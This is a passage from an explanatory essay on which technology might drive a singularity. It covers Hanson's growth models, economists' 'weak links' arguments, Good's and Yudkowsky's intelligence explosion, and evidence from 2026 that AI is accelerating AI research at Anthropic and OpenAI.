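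Lists based on convergence have been slow to reflect this. An early exception was GRAIN (genomics, robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology), which the bioethicist Fabrice Jotterand used in 2008. Grinin and colleagues mention it, but reply only that the full set of technologies will be larger and must include medicine. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* of June 2025 names AI as one of eight fields, along with robotics, engineering biology, advanced materials, energy, quantum technologies, spatial intelligence and new forms of computing. This list still ranks AI equally with fields that increasingly depend on it.

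## Hanson and later growth economists: the technology that replaces human labour

The lists based on convergence include a technology because it helps the others advance. The economist Robin Hanson instead asks how much a technology could raise the growth rate of the whole economy. In his view, almost all inventions, including most of those on the lists, would raise it very little. The exception is a machine that can do people's work, even if it is no smarter than they are.

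### Three eras and two transitions

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, part of IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report, Hanson treats a singularity as a sudden break with earlier trends, after which change is far faster. He thinks this has happened at least twice. The early human population grew from about 10,000 two million years ago to about 4 million when farming began, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years.

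| Era | Doubling time | Doublings by 2008 | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 | 60 times |

If the next era were also 60 to 250 times faster, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article gives "a week to a month", which does not follow from these figures. That range is closer to the result of his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which combined three exponential curves to fit 54 estimates of world output. In that fit, the industrial economy is still emerging from the older, slower one, and its underlying doubling time is 6.3 years. The next era's doubling time would then be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

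The pattern depends on two transitions. Hanson suggests two earlier ones, in the growth of animal brains and of the universe, but calls them very speculative. The data are also weak, since nobody measured output before modern times and historians infer it from rough population estimates.

The date of the next transition is harder still to predict. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, it is already overdue, but if the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth did, it should come in about 2075. In his 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson cited a median forecast from his historical work that the economy would begin doubling every year or two in about 2025. It is growing by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Hanson said on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine had made the opening of his article too bold.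 The printed version says that he expects a break more dramatic than the earlier ones, while his last draft said only that there might be one just as dramatic.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, which suggests that economic growth may not have had separate eras. On this curve, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small deviations. The median estimate for when the curve reaches infinity is 2047. Roodman acknowledges that infinite output is physically impossible, and that income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it seems, and could either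 grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

### The income-share test

Neither pattern shows which technology would cause the next acceleration. Hanson narrows the candidates using the law of diminishing returns. A product or an economy has many parts, and repeatedly improving one of them brings smaller and smaller gains to the whole.

If energy took 5 per cent of all spending and became free, the people and equipment that now supply it could make other things, and output would rise by 5/95, or a little over 5 per cent. People would also find new uses for cheap energy, such as removing salt from seawater, and the gain might grow over time. But once the economy had adjusted, growth would return to its old rate. Hanson pointed out in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) that even free electricity generation would have only a minor effect at first, because customers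 pay mostly for delivery.

Nanotechnology also affects too small a share of the economy to drive a singularity, since Hanson put manufacturing at less than 10 per cent of the US economy. Farming, mining, transport, communications and construction are each too small as well.

Labour's share of income is far larger. Hanson says that about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and that much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. A narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits, comes to roughly half of US gross domestic income, still about ten times energy's share in the example.

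A weakness of the test is that farming and factories would have failed it at first, because they too began as tiny parts of the economy. Hanson's historical paper suggests an answer, since it finds that farming mostly replaced hunting, while industry and farming helped each other. A technology that can take over what the rest of the economy does may start small and keep growing at its own pace. Cheap electricity, however abundant, cannot take over work such as teaching a class or drawing up a contract. The relevant share is therefore the share of work a technology could eventually do, which is harder to measure than its present sales.

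### What changes when machines do the work

A large income share would still produce only a large one-off gain. Labour is also special because an economy cannot add people the way it can build more machines within months.

The standard way to show this is the equation

Y = AK^a L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K the number of machines, L the number of workers and A the level of technology. The number a, usually about a third, sets how much machines contribute. If A is 1, 100 machines and 100 workers produce 100 units a year. With 200 machines, the same workers produce only 126 units, because each now has two machines to look after.

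If people spend a fifth of output on new machines, at one unit each, and a twentieth of all machines wear out every year, growth slows and eventually stops. At 800 machines, output is 200 units, so a fifth of it buys 40 new machines, which only replace the 40 that wear out. Adding machines has doubled output by then but cannot raise it further.

Suppose next that some machines can do a worker's job and also cost one unit each. Their owners do best by using a third of the machines as equipment and two thirds as workers. Human workers soon become a small minority and can be ignored in the calculation. K and L now rise together, so output is proportional to the total number of machines, at about 0.53 units per machine. Investing a fifth of output adds 10.6 per cent to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 5 per cent, so the economy grows by 5.6 per cent a year without any improvement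 in technology. If machine workers cost an eighth as much, output per unit of investment is four times as high and growth rises to 37 per cent a year.

The example leaves out land and raw materials, which nobody can multiply in this way. Hanson's 1998 model allows for them by making returns to all the other inputs diminish, and it includes the falling price of computers. The growth rate is

g = (t + αh + cp) / (1 − b − c)

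Here t is general technical progress, h the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, b and c show how much labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson used 1 per cent for t, 1.5 per cent for h, and about 35 per cent for p, which halves the price of computers every two years. With weights of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers, the result is

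(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.043

That is 4.3 per cent a year, or one doubling every 16 years. When computers take over people's jobs, the weight of 0.25 moves from labour to computers:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45

In this scenario, the economy grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles in 18 months. The fraction's numerator is larger because a technology that rapidly becomes cheaper does most of the work, and its denominator is smaller because investment can increase more of the inputs.

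Hanson called these assumptions conservative. He also tried a version in which technology improves with use. In that version, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. A model this sensitive is a poor guide to how fast growth would be, though the direction of the change is clear.

### Brain emulations as workers

Hanson's favoured machine worker is a whole brain emulation. In 2008 he thought copying a brain offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century, because it could be done without first understanding how the mind works. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the next copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less.

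Emulations also make a sudden change easier to explain. Machines have been taking over jobs for centuries without any explosion, and in most cases they raised the incomes of people in other jobs. Cars put saddle makers out of work but increased the demand for machinists and designers. Hanson, like Moravec, pictures jobs as a landscape and machines as a rising sea that covers the jobs they take over. An emulation would be about as good as a person at most jobs, so much of the landscape is a nearly level plateau, and a small further fall in the price of emulations would flood all of it at once.

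The machine population would then grow faster than the economy. Hanson expected wages to fall to the cost of running a machine, far below what a person needs to live on. He expected people who owned land or shares to become very rich. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about such a society, he thought its economy might double every month or so.

Hanson says that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough for the growth argument, whether they were emulations or came about some other way, and whether or not they kept getting cleverer. Today's AI models are another candidate. They do not closely match his plateau, because they are far better than most people at some tasks and much worse at others, so they may take over jobs more gradually than emulations would.

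### The industrial explosion

Much of the world's work is physical, and AI cannot do it without robots or human workers. The Forethought essay *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes how growth might speed up in stages as AI overcomes this limit.

At first AI would direct human workers. Someone who had never wired a house could do it with an AI watching through a camera and giving instructions, and AI managers could reorganise factories and supply chains. The essay argues that physical output might grow tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the manual work, including building robots and factories. With present physical technology, the whole system might double about once a year. Nanotechnology would come last, with tiny machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

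In this account, AI is the trigger and nanotechnology is one of the products. The robot-factory stage is a physical version of the toy model above, with machines supplying both the equipment and the labour. Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for this kind of self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. Bacteria and plants show that physical things can copy themselves quickly from common materials, although a factory needs many more kinds of parts than a bacterium does.

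The tenfold rise is the least certain of these estimates. AI can tell a bricklayer what to do next, but mortar still takes time to set and a port can unload only a limited number of ships. A doubling time of a year is easier to imagine given that much of a factory's cost is ultimately the labour of making its machines, steel and concrete.

Growth at these speeds could not continue for long. The Earth receives several thousand times as much power from the sun as people now use. If energy use rose in step with output, output could double only 12 or 13 times before people were using all of that power. This would take about 13 years if output doubled every year, or three months if it doubled every week. Hanson also thought that a much faster era would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

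### Tasks that machines cannot do

Economists' main objection is that growth is limited by the work that machines have not yet taken over. Hanson made a version of this objection in 1998, when he doubted that any single technology could quickly bring about very fast growth. He wrote that computers were getting cheaper very fast, but the bottleneck was training professionals who understood both computers and a particular business, which took years. Machine labour could overcome this limit only if it could do the training and almost all other work too.

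Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have turned the objection into a model. They call the remaining human tasks "weak links", after the saying about chains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks without limit and at no cost, while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

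(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending on those tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.3, buyers use only about 3 per cent less of a task when its relative price rises by 10 per cent.

| Tasks that become free | Share of spending | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
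|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Energy | 5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| Half of all paid work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Hanson's income-share test matches the column for σ = 0.5, in which a small sector is worth about its share of spending. But his growth model implicitly sets σ at 1, where even one unlimited input would make output unlimited. A few exclusively human jobs therefore slow growth only slightly in his model. When he left 0.05 of the original 0.25 with people, the doubling time rose only from 18 to 27 months. With σ at 0.3, those jobs would eventually hold back the rest of the economy.

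The history of computing supports a low value. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, as it has for 150 years. If computing could easily replace other things, people should have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell. Instead, its share of the economy has stayed at a few per cent.

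Estimates of σ from past data may still be too low for the future. People reorganise production when something becomes cheap enough, but this can take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around them. A low σ also matters less if machines eventually do every task, because human tasks then no longer limit output.

Jones and Tonetti accept that full automation would make growth explode, but they dispute how soon. In their model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines improve as they have in American business since 1950, growth is still only 2.5 per cent a year in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been if growth had stayed steady. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and income becomes infinite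 in about 2060.

Their estimate of past automation is shaky. No official figures exist for the share of tasks that machines took over each year, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at a task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

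Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that Jones expects automation too late. Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13 per cent in 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth above 30 per cent explosive. Davidson takes such growth seriously because larger populations once produced more inventions, which raised output and so supported still larger populations. This loop broke when parents began to have fewer children. Davidson argues that AI that replaced workers would restore it, since more output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more inventions.

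*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against and found that few were likely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was not justified. Regulation, shortages of physical inputs and the pace of automation could all change the result.

The usual baseline of steady exponential growth is in doubt. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that productivity in many countries has risen by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. Productivity that starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year reaches 200 after fifty years, while at 2 per cent a year it reaches 269. If this finding is right, the percentage growth rate falls unless something new keeps increasing the yearly amount, and AI may be needed just to maintain the old rate.

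### Growth and productivity figures

Output per hour is a simple measure of whether machines are replacing labour. In American businesses outside farming, it has risen by about 2 per cent a year on average since the 1940s. Total output is a less reliable guide, because it includes spending on data centres even if their AI never makes anyone more productive.

Economists disagree about how much AI will add to productivity over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's assumptions and put the gain at 0.7 points a year.

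Acemoglu's figure implies that productivity after ten years would be at most 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and the other figure implies a gain of about 7 per cent. Either effect would be hard to see at first, because productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next.

If technology is replacing human labour, pay should make up a falling share of national income. The American share has been falling slowly since about 1970, when it was around 58 per cent, so AI can't be the main cause. Economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies.

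Even several decades of growth figures might not show whether an explosion is coming. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 per cent of them for ever. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, but falls towards half a per cent a year if people keep some. The faster scenario is much easier to check, since growth would exceed 6 per cent by 2030.

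## Good, Yudkowsky and the AI companies: AI that improves AI

Growth economists ask when machines could do most of the world's work, but I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the leading AI companies focus on one job, designing better AI. They see AI as the driver of a singularity because it could take over its own development, whereas a gene sequencer or a robot arm needs someone else to invent its successor. If AI did take over, progress could speed up enormously inside a few companies long before it affected national growth figures.

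### Good's argument

Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
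3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He also thought they would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and much of his paper is about how groups of brain cells might store memories and meanings. Today's AI developers have made a lot of progress without that understanding.

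The second premise is hard to deny, but designing a machine is only part of making one. Someone also has to build and test it. Making a chip requires a factory, and training an AI model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips.

The fourth step is the weakest, because Good gave no reason why the gains would not shrink from one machine to the next. Chalmers later tried to supply one with his proportionality thesis.

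A machine that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else could start the process Good described, so he didn't need to require that it surpass humans in every intellectual activity.

### An AI built to improve itself

Around 2000 Yudkowsky proposed building an AI specifically to improve itself. This "seed AI" could start out well below human intelligence if it understood its own design well enough to improve it, and each improvement would help it find the next. He called the process recursive self-improvement, which AI companies now abbreviate as RSI.

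In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he thought AI differed from everything before it. People have improved their tools, schools and scientific methods, but always with brains they cannot redesign. In an AI, the part that does the improving is software, so it can be improved too. He compared the result to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction there died away when each generation of neutrons was slightly smaller than the last, but doubled every two minutes when each was 1.0006 times as large.

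He also discussed EURISKO, the program Drexler had admired, which did not cross that threshold. It could change its own rules, including the rules it used for finding new rules, but it still stopped producing useful ideas. Being able to modify itself evidently does not keep a program improving if each change does little to produce another.

AI agents now write training code, prepare data and run experiments for the next model. This is closer to Good's picture of machines designing other machines than to the self-improvement Yudkowsky imagined. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers set by training, and neither a person nor the model can improve them much by reading them. Each generation therefore needs a new training run, although developers can make smaller improvements to a finished model more quickly.

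### Algorithms, chips and factories

AI itself depends on several technologies, so even an account that names AI as the only driver involves more than one. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide them into software, chip technology and chip production. Software includes training algorithms, AI-generated data and ways of using more computing power to answer a question. Chip technology is the design and research done by companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Chip production covers everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories.

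They expect AI to automate these in that order. Software comes first because AI companies can observe their own programmers and collect data on everything they do. Chipmaking knowledge is harder to automate because much of it passes from one specialist to another and takes physical experiments to check. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, so only the slowest of the three loops requires the body that Brooks thought essential to intelligence.

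Each type of explosion adds a loop to the one before. The table gives the estimates in "effective compute", computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it.

| Type of explosion | What AI must automate | Longest delay | Chance that progress would accelerate | Added room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software research | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10¹³ times |
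| AI-technology | Software and chip research | Many months to make a new stock of chips | About 75% | A further 10⁶ times |
| Full-stack | Software and chip research, and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | A further 10⁵ times, or 10¹⁴ using all the sun's energy |

A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The software loop could therefore produce up to about four such improvements. The probabilities assume full automation has already happened and leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

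The first two loops already exist on a small scale. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. It had found a way to cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent and had simplified a circuit for one of the company's AI chips. A 1 per cent saving would not start a runaway, but AI had improved both its own software and its own hardware.

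### When software alone would be enough

Whether software progress could keep accelerating without more chips depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

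If r is 1.2, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, to double efficiency. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but with twice as many researchers it takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
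|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 months | 6 months | 14 months | 74 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months | 19 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. With r at 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after about 27 months, though growth would stop after 43 doublings, at the estimated limit of a 10¹³-fold gain. Well before that, the doublings would take less time than developers now need to train a model. Each new model would then have to deliver several doublings at once, or the gains would have to come from improving existing models.

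In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5. Both ranges include values below 1, so the estimated chance of a software explosion is only about a half.

Even the central estimate may be too high. Researchers usually calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. But some algorithms help more in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. In recent years companies have kept making their runs larger, so they have seen the larger gain. With a fixed number of chips,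 they might see only the smaller one.

Davidson also imagines a company that compares its 2026 algorithms with those of 2025. The new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient at the larger scale of 2026, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Using the second figure lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so progress would fizzle out instead of exploding. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow little in that time. He has asked them to publish the data that would settle this.

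### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether such a loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the study with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

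METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

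Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. The tests also consist mainly of clearly specified tasks, so they may not reflect progress on messier work.

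Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that AI progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called the figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take the estimate largely on trust.

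Progress can also speed up in other ways. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. People discovered that method without much help from AI. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, during the period METR used for comparison, so they cannot easily explain a further speed-up that began a year later.

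### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

Capabilities grow because companies find better algorithms and use more computing power. If algorithms normally provide between half and two thirds of the growth, they have to improve two and a half to three times as fast to double the overall rate while computing power grows at its usual pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying labour by nine only triples the rate at which algorithms improve, because the square root of nine is three. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour must increase four- to ninefold. She then raises this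 to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's employees estimated that internal models made them about twelve times as productive. But people judge such gains badly. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

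The amount of code researchers write is easier to measure but needs some interpretation. A July note by METR (2026) considered what it would mean if Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code. If coding had taken half their time, then under a standard economic model they would be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Other models also gave a factor of more than two, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before.

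Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. This is separate from the power used to train the final models. He uses a formula in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

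Tripling software progress would take about 7.4 times as much labour if computing power stayed the same, but only three times as much if the company also tripled its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the added computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

The company may have bought the chips to keep up with its AI researchers, in which case AI still caused the extra spending. But a loop that needs more chips at every stage is not a software explosion, and it can go no faster than companies can obtain the chips.

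The METR result is also weak evidence about r. Automating research speeds up progress even when r is below 1, but progress then slows down again. Showing that r is above 1 would require progress to keep accelerating while computing power stayed about the same.

### OpenAI's research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said its research division was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

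People were still directing much of the work. They had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the agents may not be the only cause.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the harder coding tasks involved in running finished models.

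These are real tasks from a working laboratory, so they are better evidence than an exam. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably choose ones they expect the agents to manage, so the 46 per cent is not a share of all AI research. The rise from 23 to 46 per cent also does not mean that research goes twice as fast, because the remaining tasks take up more of people's time and can delay everything else. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures.

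### Could compute stop the loop?

The main argument against a software explosion is that ideas are of little use until somebody tests them, and testing requires chips. A million AI researchers sharing today's computers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Jones and Tonetti's formula for "weak links" gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose staff and computing each account for half the cost of research, and AI makes the staff free and unlimited. If σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.5, software research could go at most twice as fast. If σ is 0.75, it could go up to eight times as fast. Cotra estimates that algorithms are already improving two and a half to three times as fast, which is above the first limit. If she is right, either researchers can replace experiments more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies or, as Tadepalli argues, extra chips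 account for part of the speed-up.

There is a good case that researchers can run their experiments with less computing power. They can choose better experiments, find mistakes before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Checking runs is already the task OpenAI's agents do best. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. It is hard to reduce the computing power needed for the largest tests, though, because the benefits of some algorithms appear only at full scale.

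Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has provided evidence for both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that better algorithms had been the dominant cause of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the best available at the time. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so some leading models three years later needed less than five times as much computation. This is consistent with the idea that software alone could drive progress.

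But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can use a modest amount of computing power for a final training run and much more to discover the algorithms behind it. His figures show that better software has replaced larger training runs, but not that it could have done so without more experiments.

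The loop could also end through diminishing returns, if each new algorithm is harder to find than the last. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, and a year is a short time if the limits are a thousandfold improvement away.

Even if software research stalled, better chips and more factories could keep the process going more slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would advance very quickly even without a software loop. They expect roughly a century of progress in a decade once AI can do the work of human researchers, even if companies soon stop adding computing power. That would meet the looser definitions of a singularity, though it would not be the intelligence explosion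 Good described.

People might also stop the loop deliberately. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Kaplan has responded to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits and not pass them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

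Limiting particular models may slow a company's AI research less than expected. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their hacking ability, and the computing power devoted to them fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, and the increased computing power used there offset about 85 per cent of the reduction. To slow its research as a whole, a company would also have to limit its use of the freed chips.

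### Those who say it has begun

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the start of his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started". He named the use of AI in AI research as the cause. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times as productive. He called using AI to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that it was different from an AI rewriting its own code without help.

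Altman expected useful robots to come later, in about 2027. He thought that once people had built the first million humanoids, these could run the supply chain that makes more robots, chip factories and data centres. This full-stack loop resembles Musk's picture of robots building robots. Altman thought AI might help scientists invent high-bandwidth links between brains and computers, whereas Vinge had once thought such links could themselves bring about the singularity.

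In February 2026 Altman told a summit in Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away. He said that by the end of 2028, data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. His company, OpenAI, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more careful in a speech in October 2025. He thought AI was not yet improving itself but had begun to improve "bits of the next AI", with increasing independence. A few years earlier, it had been useless for this. METR's study of Anthropic a year later broadly supports his description. Anthropic has set a formal threshold for when AI doubles the speed of progress. In early November 2026, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought METR's findings suggested it already had. In an amended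 filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, go further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where they calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be an AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers. Much of the change in their forecast rests on METR's estimate, so the case for it would be considerably weaker if Tadepalli is right about the chips.

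Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also puts AI first. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* calls him the most measured of the AI leaders, yet he regularly predicts that AI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. But at Davos in January 2026 he said it remained to be seen whether AI could improve itself without a human taking part. He thought this would be easier in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in natural science, where checking it takes an experiment.

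Hassabis has suggested that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade. This treats medical advances as a product of AI, whereas Grinin and his colleagues had expected medicine to lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He did not expect much faster progress, because cells and patients take time to respond however intelligent the researcher is.
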